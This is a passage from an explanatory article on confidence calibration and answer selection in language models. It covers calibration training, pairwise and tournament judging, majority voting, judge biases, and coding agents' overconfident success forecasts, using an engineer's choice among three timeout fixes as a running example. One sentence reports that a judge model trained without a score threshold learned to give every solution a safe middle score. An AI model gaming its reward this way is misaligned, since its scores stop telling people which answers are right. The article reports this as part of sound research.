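| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC when combined with four other reinforcement methods, with no loss of average accuracy. By itself, it made discrimination worse outside mathematics, so the reinforcement stage is still necessary. When the model had to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which allows many ties, the two stages together reached an AUROC of 0.796 on mathematics, lower than with percentages.

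On unfamiliar tasks, adding CalibSFT to RLCR improved calibration far more than discrimination (AUROC rose by only 0.02). These AUROCs are pooled over many questions, so they are weak evidence of how well confidence ranks the candidate answers to a single question.

### Training on whole lists

RLCR trains a model to give one answer at a time. Puri and colleagues extended it to lists in a method called Multi-Answer RLCR. The model writes *K* candidates with a confidence for each in a single response, and receives

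*R* = Σ *z*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

The first part of the reward counts the correct candidates, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the list. A separate reward for format sets the 100% limit on rival candidates described earlier and also encourages the model to make the candidates different.

In the timeout example, the list always contains the right fix, so the first part is always 1. If A is right, the informed report of 80%, 15% and 5% earns

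1 − (0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05²)/3 = 0.98.

The table compares this report with the two flat ones from the section on calibration. The averages use the true chances of the three fixes.

| Report | A is right | B is right | C is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Flat-33: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Flat-80: 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

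The flat-80 report would also lose the format reward, because its confidences total 240%. The informed report does best on average, even though it earns less than the flat-33 report when B or C is right. Unlike the correction methods that divide by the total, this reward gives the model an incentive to move from the flat-33 report to the informed one.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three candidate answers for medical diagnosis, questions with missing information and short programming tasks. The next table compares the model's confidence that a list contains a right answer with that of a list-writing model they rewarded only for correctness. It also compares the confidence in the first candidate with that of a model they trained with RLCR to give one answer.

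| Task | Set-level ECE, correctness reward | Set-level ECE, Multi-Answer RLCR | First-candidate ECE, single-answer RLCR | First-candidate ECE, Multi-Answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Missing information | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The method worked very well on diagnosis and fairly well on programming, although an ECE of 0.26 or 0.37 is still high. It did poorly on the questions with missing information. Each of these had only one right answer, and fewer than 30% of the lists contained it, so the confidences should usually have totalled well below 100%. But the model strongly tended to produce confidences that totalled exactly 100%, and training did not change this. Puri and colleagues conclude that the model didn't explore enough alternatives, which is much like the problem CalibSFT addresses. This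 tendency would mislead the engineer when the real cause is missing from the list, because the total would suggest that one of the three fixes must work.

A model can be well calibrated on diagnosis without ranking the diagnoses well. Over all three candidates, ECE fell from 0.10 with the correctness reward to 0.04, but the Brier score fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. A constant gap of ten points between confidence and accuracy adds 0.01 to the Brier score, so better calibration alone could account for that drop.

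Training on lists also improved coverage, a score based on the number of right answers among three candidates. Compared with three separate attempts by the single-answer model, coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on diagnosis, from 0.22 to 0.27 with missing information, and from 0.89 to 1.38 on programming. The lists took less than half as much text. With missing information, the first candidate was right slightly more often than a single answer, but on diagnosis it was plausible less often (43% against 55%).

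The calibration part of the reward probably didn't cause that loss, because models trained only for correctness showed a similar fall, from 50% to 42%. A more likely reason is that the reward counts correct candidates anywhere on the list. Moving the best diagnosis from first place to third doesn't lower the reward, so users of such a list should rely on the stated confidences more than on the order.

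Training for single answers also makes repeated attempts more alike. Puri and colleagues trained one model to give a single diagnosis and another to list three, rewarding both only for correctness. They then collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model. The single-answer model's 30 separate attempts produced about four different diagnoses on average, while the other model's ten lists produced about eight. So if an assistant keeps proposing A in separate attempts at the timeout, part of the agreement may come from this kind of training and not from strong evidence for A.

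### Rewarding the right order

Training for correctness can also make a model worse at ranking its own attempts. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO, a common training method that generates a group of attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They found that as accuracy rose during training, right attempts became steadily less likely to have a higher average token probability than wrong attempts at the same question.

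They prove that GRPO in effect optimizes for a wider average gap in log probability between right and wrong attempts. A wide average gap doesn't guarantee a good ranking. For example, if two right-wrong pairs have gaps of 2 and −1, the average is 0.5, but the negative gap means that the wrong attempt in the second pair is more probable. Gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 have a lower average, 0.45, but put both pairs in the right order. In practice, training also made both right and wrong attempts more probable, especially on easy questions.

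Their alternative, CAPO, replaces the plain gap with the penalty

log(1 + e^(−gap/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. With τ = 1, the average penalty is 0.72 for the gaps of 2 and −1, and 0.49 for 0.5 and 0.4, so training now favours the correct order. Once a pair is clearly in the right order, widening its gap brings little further benefit, and training concentrates on the pairs that are still wrong. In a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, CAPO improved the ranking score by up to 15% compared with GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. It also raised accuracy by up to 5% in tasks that combine or choose among repeated attempts. This is direct evidence of better ranking within a problem, but for token probabilities, which most users cannot see.

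A model's stated confidence depends a lot on the target it learns to match. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI developer Cohere, trained two models based on the company's own designs and distinguished confidence before the model starts reasoning from confidence after it has answered. If eight of ten attempts at a question succeed, the target before reasoning is 80% for all ten. The target after answering is 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one. Only the target after answering can teach a model to separate rival answers to one question, because the target before reasoning is the same for all of them.

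CALIBER trains both confidences. On mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, it had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method. It also had the highest AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

Two other methods apply the same idea to different signals. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards right attempts for agreeing with other attempts at the same question, and wrong attempts for disagreeing with them. This should make agreement a better sign that an answer is right when someone asks an assistant about the same timeout many times. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains the model, within a single attempt, to be more confident at stages of the reasoning that are likely to lead to a right answer than at less reliable ones.

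The most direct approach to ranking stated confidences comes from Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models that answer questions about images, and compared every right attempt with every wrong attempt at the same question. The penalty for each pair is

max(0, 0.05 − (*q*⁺ − *q*⁻)),

where *q*⁺ is the stated confidence in the right attempt and *q*⁻ that in the wrong one. The penalty disappears once the right attempt is at least five points ahead.

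This penalty raised accuracy in all three models tested, by 3 to 12 percentage points, but ECE became slightly worse in two of them. Adding a second penalty, for staying just as confident when the image was degraded, brought ECE below its original level in all three. Neither accuracy nor ECE measures whether right attempts ranked higher than wrong ones, so the evidence that the ranking penalty improves ranking is indirect.

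A model that satisfies this penalty perfectly still might not help the engineer much. Confidences of 80%, 75% and 70% for A, B and C would satisfy it whenever A is right. But an engineer who divides them by the repair times would still start with C, as with the inflated report, because rewarding only the order does not teach the model how much more likely A is to work.

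## Letting the model compare its candidates

The engineer cannot retrain the assistant but can ask it which of two fixes is more likely to work, instead of asking how likely each one is to work. The engineer can also describe the timeout again in a new conversation and see which fix the assistant proposes again. Both approaches often rank candidates better than separate ratings do.

### Four ways to choose

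A model can score each candidate alone, compare candidates two at a time, or score a group together. Self-consistency involves asking the original question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears, so it needs no judging. The table shows the work each method takes for eight candidates. The counts for the three kinds of judging come from *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026).

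| Method | What the model sees | Extra calls for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | One candidate | 8 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two candidates | 28 to cover every pair |
| Group scoring | Several candidates, or all | 1 if it sees all eight |
| Self-consistency | Only the question | None after the eight attempts |

Kang and colleagues tested the three kinds of judging on a 9-billion-parameter model that completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. At each step, the model proposed eight commands and then chose one to run. It completed 50.0% of tasks when it ran its first proposal and 51.0% when it chose from the whole list. Isolated scoring did slightly better, and pairwise comparison reached 54.8%. But pairwise comparison used about 126,000 output tokens per run, versus 7,000 for isolated scoring. When a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose from the whole list,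 success rose to 68.0%, so the choice of judge mattered more than the judging method.

### Scores without a common scale

When a model scores each fix in a separate conversation, nothing ties an 8 in one conversation to an 8 in another. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, relate this to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of contests. It gives each candidate *i* a hidden strength *u*ᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

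1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))).

Each contest depends only on the difference between the two candidates' strengths. Adding 5 to every strength would leave every contest unchanged, so a strength is meaningful only relative to the others.

Scoring each fix in isolation could work in principle, because the chance that a fix works has an absolute scale. In practice, the scores often bunch near the maximum, just as stated confidence does. In one of Singh and colleagues' programming examples, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were right. At least eight of the 12 were wrong, including the one the model selected, which was too slow for large inputs.

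Comparing two candidates is easier partly because it directs attention to where they differ. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use the analogy of an optometrist, who asks patients which of two lenses is clearer instead of asking for their prescription. For the timeout, fixes A and B each sound sensible alone, but comparing them raises the question of whether the symptoms point to a slow query or a shortage of connections.

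Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from a mathematics competition, a problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The product can be 576 or 1/576, but a common mistake is to assume that all three numbers are greater than 1, which leaves only 576. The model GPT-OSS-20B scored one solution with this mistake 20 times with no others to compare it to, and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of those cases. When the model scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 cases. In one of these groups, a single solution had the answer 1/576, and the disagreement led the model to check whether numbers below 1 were allowed.

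Stronger models also judge candidates more accurately when they compare them than when they score them separately. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), models had to tell a plan for a machine-learning experiment from a copy with a deliberate flaw. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored the plans separately, even though each score was an average of three ratings. The best, Claude Opus 5, picked the sounder plan 68.8% of the time with separate scores, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two versions typically differed in only 2% of their text, so comparing them almost showed the models where the flaw was. Comparison may help less with three fixes for a timeout, which differ in nearly everything.

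A comparison also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong, as when an expired certificate is causing the timeouts.

### The V1 tournament

Comparing every pair soon becomes expensive, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs. V1, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses between 16 and 48 comparisons instead. In each one, the model reads the problem and two candidates, reasons about them and rates both from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the margin determines how much the result counts:

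*w*ᵢⱼ = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, 0.1),

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two ratings. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins,

μᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose fix A beats B by 9 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 6. Each fix has one win and one loss, so counting wins would leave a three-way tie. The weights of these comparisons are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so A's narrow loss to C counts for little, and the final scores are 0.83 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.25 for C.

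The tournament first pairs the candidates at random, then gives each one that has met fewer than two opponents another opponent with a similar score, so that no candidate is overlooked. The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. After each round, the method sorts the candidates by score and matches near neighbours, preferably ones that have not yet met. These close matches are more informative than a match between a clear leader and a clear loser because they can change the order.

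In one programming test with 16 candidates per problem, GPT-OSS-20B selected a correct program for 73.3% of the problems with V1 and 66.1% with isolated scoring. The smaller Qwen3-4B did so for 46.1% and 39.4%. On competition mathematics, the gains from V1 were 10.0 and 6.7 points. V1 still led when both methods used the same number of calls. With 64 calls, including those used to generate the candidates, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming with V1 and 33% with isolated scoring.

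Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight patches for each of 300 real software bugs, without running any code. The chosen patch fixed the bug in 33.3% of cases when the model compared patches in a tournament and 28.3% when it scored each patch in isolation. Always taking the first patch fixed 26.3%. Comparison sometimes made the choice worse. For one bug in the web framework Django, the model picked a short, correct patch when scoring in isolation, but in the tournament it picked a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough beside the short one.

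They also trained a model to write solutions and compare them. The judging part of the reward counts only scores of at least 0.8 for a right solution or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. Without this threshold, the model learned to give every solution a safe score in the middle. After training, the selected programs were right 53.9% of the time on one test, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score each solution separately. But the reward doesn't favour calibrated scores. For a solution with an 80% chance of being right, a score of 1 earns 0.80 on average, while a score of 0.8 earns 0.64.

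### Steadier rankings, persistent mistakes

If one comparison is unreliable, repeating it and averaging the results should help. Buvanesh and colleagues show how far it helps by splitting ranking error, the share of right-wrong pairs in the wrong order, into two parts. Let *p* be the chance that a judging procedure puts the wrong candidate of a pair first. Then

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

They call *p*² the squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) the variance. Take two pairs:

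- wrong order 30% of the time: 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.21
- wrong order 90% of the time: 0.90 = 0.81 + 0.09

The error in the first pair is mostly variance. If the right candidate has the higher rating on average, averaging many ratings will bring the pair's error close to zero. In the second pair the wrong candidate has the higher average rating, so averaging more ratings only makes it more likely to be ranked first.

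The SCORPIO method shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four, and has the model compare the members of each group and rate each from 1 to 10. It repeats this with new random groups and averages each candidate's ratings. One round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls, while scoring each candidate separately takes 128. Larger groups save more calls, but groups of eight increased bias on programming problems, perhaps because the model had too much to compare at once.

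The tests of SCORPIO used two small open models, with 128 candidates for each problem. On mathematics and puzzles, its peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of V1 or isolated scoring, whichever did better, and it matched their best results with 17–41% less compute. On programming problems, all three methods had similar peak accuracy.

More computation made the rankings steadier, but accuracy levelled off. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, variance fell by 19–28% while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error, and Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate that this share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds. On average, the selected candidate's accuracy was 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, the rate at which at least one of the 128 candidates was right. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight candidates for each computer task,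 the gap was still about 9 points.

Better selection would help leading models too. Buvanesh and colleagues cite gains from pass@1 to pass@5 of 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work. Choosing among five attempts could add at most that much, and only if the judge always recognised a correct attempt.

The two groups used the same programming test and the same model but disagree about how to pair candidates. Singh and colleagues found that V1 selected a correct program 76.3% of the time and random pairing 72.5%. Buvanesh and colleagues found that when they allowed more computation, random pairing had a ranking error equal to or lower than V1's. The test has 131 problems, so the difference Singh and colleagues found is five problems. A user with three candidates doesn't need to worry about how to pair them.

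Asking the model to merge its candidates into a better one can fail for the same reason. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran an existing merging method for ten rounds, starting with 128 candidates instead of 8 lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the candidates began with a fault that made almost every affected answer fail, and the fault spread to 40%. Dropping the lower-rated half of the candidates before each merge nearly eliminated the fault.

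### Changing the judge or the question

Asking the same judge the same question again does not reduce its bias, so reducing it requires a different judge or a different question. Buvanesh and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B judging its own candidates with the larger GPT-OSS-20B judging them. With GPT-OSS as the judge, ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. Part of this improvement came from GPT-OSS being more capable. But Gemma-4-E4B, a judge of similar quality to Qwen, disagreed with it on 13.9% of the programming pairs, so different models also make different mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found that using a judge from another model family often helped more than self-judging.

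Guan and Du replaced the general question "which solution is better?" with questions about specific criteria, such as logical soundness or knowledge of the subject. Five judges compare each pair of candidates, each judge on one criterion, and the candidate with more votes goes through to the next round. The table compares this method with asking the general question five times and with self-consistency, all with eight candidates. The figures are the percentages of problems for which the selected answer was right.

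| Model and task | Self-consistency | "Which is better?", five times | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, competition mathematics | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard academic questions | 48.0 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2, competition mathematics | 26.9 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2, hard academic questions | 12.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |

The plain question did worse than counting answers in three of the four rows. The judges were smaller models than the ones that wrote the candidates, which may partly explain this, but they did better when given specific criteria. The engineer could ask separately which fix better explains why the timeouts began after the update, which fits the error messages, and which would leave some symptom unexplained.

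### Counting repeated answers

Self-consistency relies on wrong answers being scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 35% of attempts and spreads the rest over thirteen wrong answers at 5% each. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common answer in a hundred attempts will almost certainly be right.

Voting fails when more attempts agree on a wrong answer than on the right one. In the problem about the smallest product, 45 of the 128 attempts gave the right answer and 67 gave 576, which is wrong. A single attempt would have been right about 35% of the time, while a vote over many attempts would almost always choose 576. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting often fails this way for small models on hard science questions. Agreement among the first few attempts did not show which questions were safe to decide by vote.

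Step-by-step reasoning can make shared mistakes more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by confidence, which had helped the older models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, no weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote.

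Polling several models doesn't necessarily remove shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions than on open questions, because there are few wrong options.

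A comparison can replace a wrong majority answer with a right one, as it should for the smallest product, but it can also do the reverse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls the first case a rescue and the second a regression, and counts them separately because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

Counting works best for short answers, such as a number or the name of a disease, because it is easy to tell when two match. Two correct programs or system designs rarely match word for word, and grouping them by approach may hide the detail that decides whether they work. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two patches for the plotting library Matplotlib added the same check before the same line of code, but one failed because it did not indent the next line, as Python requires. A count by approach would have treated them as two votes for the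 same fix. For the timeouts, repeated attempts can therefore suggest that the query is the likely cause, but not which version of the repair is sound.

### Order and authorship

The order in which a model reads two candidates can change its verdict. Ebadian and colleagues showed models each pair of experiment plans in both orders. Counting each order separately, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan about 66% of the time, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its verdict depended on the order in about 46% of pairs. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 86–88% on the first measure and 78–79% on the second, so the order still changed their verdicts in roughly one pair in six.

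It is hard to predict whether a model will favour the candidate shown first or the one shown second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the answer shown second in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that reasoning models and leading models leaned less towards either position overall than small models did. But a model with no overall leaning can still be inconsistent if it favours the candidate shown first in some pairs and the one shown second in others.

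Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small models with random variation switched off. Repeating 100 comparisons with the candidates in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. In a larger set of pairs, verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were right 60–69% of the time, while first verdicts that changed after a swap were right 47–51% of the time. Swapping therefore helps identify comparisons where the model is effectively guessing, although a stable verdict can still be wrong.

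Models also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This may happen even if a model doesn't recognise its own writing, since a model with a mistaken belief will both state it in an answer and rate it as correct later.

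Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation for apparent self-preference, that models judge poorly on questions they cannot answer. They measured how strongly a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one, then repeated the test on the same questions with another model's wrong or inferior answer in its place. The judge often preferred the replacement too. This effect accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments, and after correcting for it, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

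If one assistant wrote all three fixes, a preference for its own work gives none of them an advantage, but that preference can bias the comparison if the engineer adds a fix from a colleague or another model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, so even among the assistant's own fixes, one based on its usual mistake may keep winning.

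### Doing it in an ordinary chat

The engineer can copy the main steps by hand. The first step is to open a new conversation and paste in the symptoms and all three fixes, without saying where they came from. Two reasons for starting a new conversation are the ownership bias described earlier and the fact that repeated answers from one line of reasoning are not independent. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes the second point about answers taken at successive stages of a single attempt, and it probably also applies to asking "are you sure?" in the same chat.

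The prompt should have the model compare the fixes before it rates them. Buvanesh and colleagues prompt the model to compare the candidates first, then reason step by step, and finally rate each one from 1 to 10. The engineer can add the specific criteria and ask the model whether an unlisted cause is more likely than any of the three.

The engineer can start three new conversations, listing the fixes in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so that each fix appears once in each position. Suppose A scores 9, 8 and 9, B scores 6, 7 and 5, and C scores 4, 3 and 6. The averages are 8.7, 6.0 and 4.3, and A leads in every order. If the leader changes with the order, the engineer should treat the fixes as tied and look for more evidence, such as the query log. The engineer could also try a stronger model, or one from another developer, as the judge, because repeating the comparison with the same model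 will not remove its bias.

The averages are ratings, not the fixes' chances of working, so dividing them by the repair times would again put C first. To account for the repair times, the engineer can ask the model whether A is more than three times as likely to work as C, although this is harder to answer than which fix is better.

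## Checking candidate code: tests, reviewers and agents' own forecasts

Comparing three fixes in a chat relies on the model's judgement alone. Code can also be run, and coding agents do this themselves. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands until it submits a change, called a patch. An engineer who asks an agent to fix the timeout wants to know how likely it is to succeed, ideally before it starts and certainly before accepting its patch.

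### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such forecasts for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software projects. The average task required changing 107 lines in about four files. Agents based on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task, and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, and in another version of this review it had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

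The table gives the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Bug-finding review afterwards | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The average forecasts were all far too high. After reviewing its patches, Gemini gave them an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% worked. Overconfidence was also much more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%.

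The forecasts hardly separated successes from failures either, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64. In all three models, the forecast made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review of the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of a setting's exact name. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

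This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the margins of error are wide. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts usually fell during a run. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, below its actual success rate. But forecasts fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a falling forecast was not a useful signal to stop the agent. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last.

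All three models are now several releases old, and newer agents may forecast better. Kaddour and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut that, too, found overconfidence about coding tasks in every model it tested. The AUROCs also compare patches for different tasks, not rival patches for one bug.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding review had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. Compared with the ordinary review, it reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

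One failed patch shows how asking a reviewer to look for bugs can help. A book catalogue's search results lacked an identifier, and the one-line patch added it to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after following the code further and noticing that another function would still leave the field out of the results.

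But a reviewer who was more pessimistic about every patch would also improve the calibration of forecasts that start out too high. To check whether the bug-finding request did more than make the reviewer pessimistic, Kaddour and colleagues measured how much it lowered the forecasts for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Average drop, working patches | Average drop, failed patches |
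|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the drop was the same for good and bad patches, so the request improved calibration but not the ranking. Fitting a simple curve from GPT's ordinary forecasts to past outcomes had the same effect with less effort, reducing the ECE to 0.01 without improving the ranking.

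For Gemini and Claude, the request lowered the forecasts for failed patches more than for successful ones, which improves the ranking. If a reviewer first gave fixes A, B and C 80% each and only A was right, Gemini's average drops would change the forecasts to 75%, 62% and 62%, and the engineer would start with A. GPT's average drops would leave all three at about 68%. The improvements for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

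Bug-finding also made the models disagree more. A forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Agreement among three models that a patch will work is therefore weak evidence that it will.

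### Confidence in tokens and lines

Token probabilities are available before anyone reviews or runs the code, but correctness depends on what the whole program does. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives the example of two programs that should compare every pair of numbers in a list. One does so, and the other compares only adjacent numbers, but the two programs have about the same average token probability.

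Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the measures were based on token probabilities or on differences between repeated attempts. On two sets of short programming exercises, the best measure for each combination of model and exercise set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. No measure was best for every combination, so a user could not know in advance which one to trust.

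Choosing the most confident programs sometimes worked. On one set of exercises, 46% of all CodeLlama's programs passed, compared with 66% of the most confident tenth. But on BigCodeBench, a harder set that relies heavily on software libraries, the same model was more confident in its failures than in its successes. It passed 6.5% of these tasks, so if confidence were irrelevant, about seven of its 114 most confident programs should have passed, but none did. The same happened with a Qwen model.

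Rescaling the confidences with past results does not solve this. On BigCodeBench, it cut CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.86 to 0.06, but stating 6.5% for every program would have scored just as well. Training the models to follow instructions did not reliably help either. It raised OpenCoder's average token probability on failed programs from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in how well confidence separated them from successful ones. DeepSeek-Coder's separation improved, but only from an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.57.

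A single score for a program also cannot show where the fault is. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimated confidence for each line. They collected programs written by GPT-4o, had stronger models repair the faulty ones with as few changes as possible, and marked every changed line as wrong. In one program, the only fault was a comparison operator on the third line.

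| Source of line confidence | AUROC for GPT-4o's lines |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 |
| Agreement with other attempts | 0.72 |
| A model's stated rating of each line | 0.75 |
| Probe on a small open model | 0.76 |
| Probe on a larger open model | 0.78 |

The probes read the hidden states of an open model while it processed GPT-4o's code, so the method also works on code from commercial models. But the probes did much worse on unfamiliar code. When Gros and Devanbu trained them only on artificial exercises and tested them on functions from real projects, AUROC fell to 0.66 for the small model and 0.63 for the larger one.

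A reviewer can use line confidence to find the part of fix A that most needs attention. It is less clear whether line confidence helps in choosing between A, B and C, because the AUROCs pool lines from many programs and a missing line can also make a patch fail.

### What a passed test is worth

Running a test gives evidence about a patch's behaviour, but most tests fail some correct patches and pass some wrong ones. Suppose a test passes 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and 30% of an agent's patches are correct. Of 1,000 patches, 300 are correct and 285 of these pass. Of the 700 wrong patches, 140 also pass. So 285 of the 425 patches that pass, or 67%, are correct.

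If only 2% of the patches are right, 19 right patches and 196 wrong ones pass, and a patch that passes has only a 9% chance of being right. The test is equally good in both cases, but on the harder problem there are many more wrong patches to slip through. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test (the prior), *t* the share of right patches that pass and *f* the share of wrong patches that pass,

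P(right | pass) = *p t* / (*p t* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

For the timeout, the chance that a fix is the right one after it passes the test depends on how likely it was beforehand. A passing test raises that chance from 80% to 95% for A, from 15% to 46% for B and from 5% to 20% for C. An engineer who tries C first because it is quick, and stops when the test passes, will usually leave the cause in place.

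Even 20% may be too high for C. The figure for *f* is an average over wrong patches, and a longer timeout is the kind of wrong patch that would pass a test of whether requests finish. If C would pass whether or not it is right, passing doesn't change the probability that it is right.

Testing every fix can improve the ranking only if the results differ. If all three pass, and the test errs independently on each fix, the chances for A, B and C remain 80%, 15% and 5%. If A fails while B and C pass, they become 5%, 71% and 24%.

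### Tests that agents write

If the engineer has no suitable test, they may ask an agent to write one. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests judge patches. They had 12 agents write tests for 619 bugs and feature requests, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches by many models. They counted a patch as right if it passed the project's official tests. The table also shows how each result would change a 30% prior, and includes the test from the previous example for comparison.

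| Author of the tests | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 89% | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 84% | 62% | 16% |
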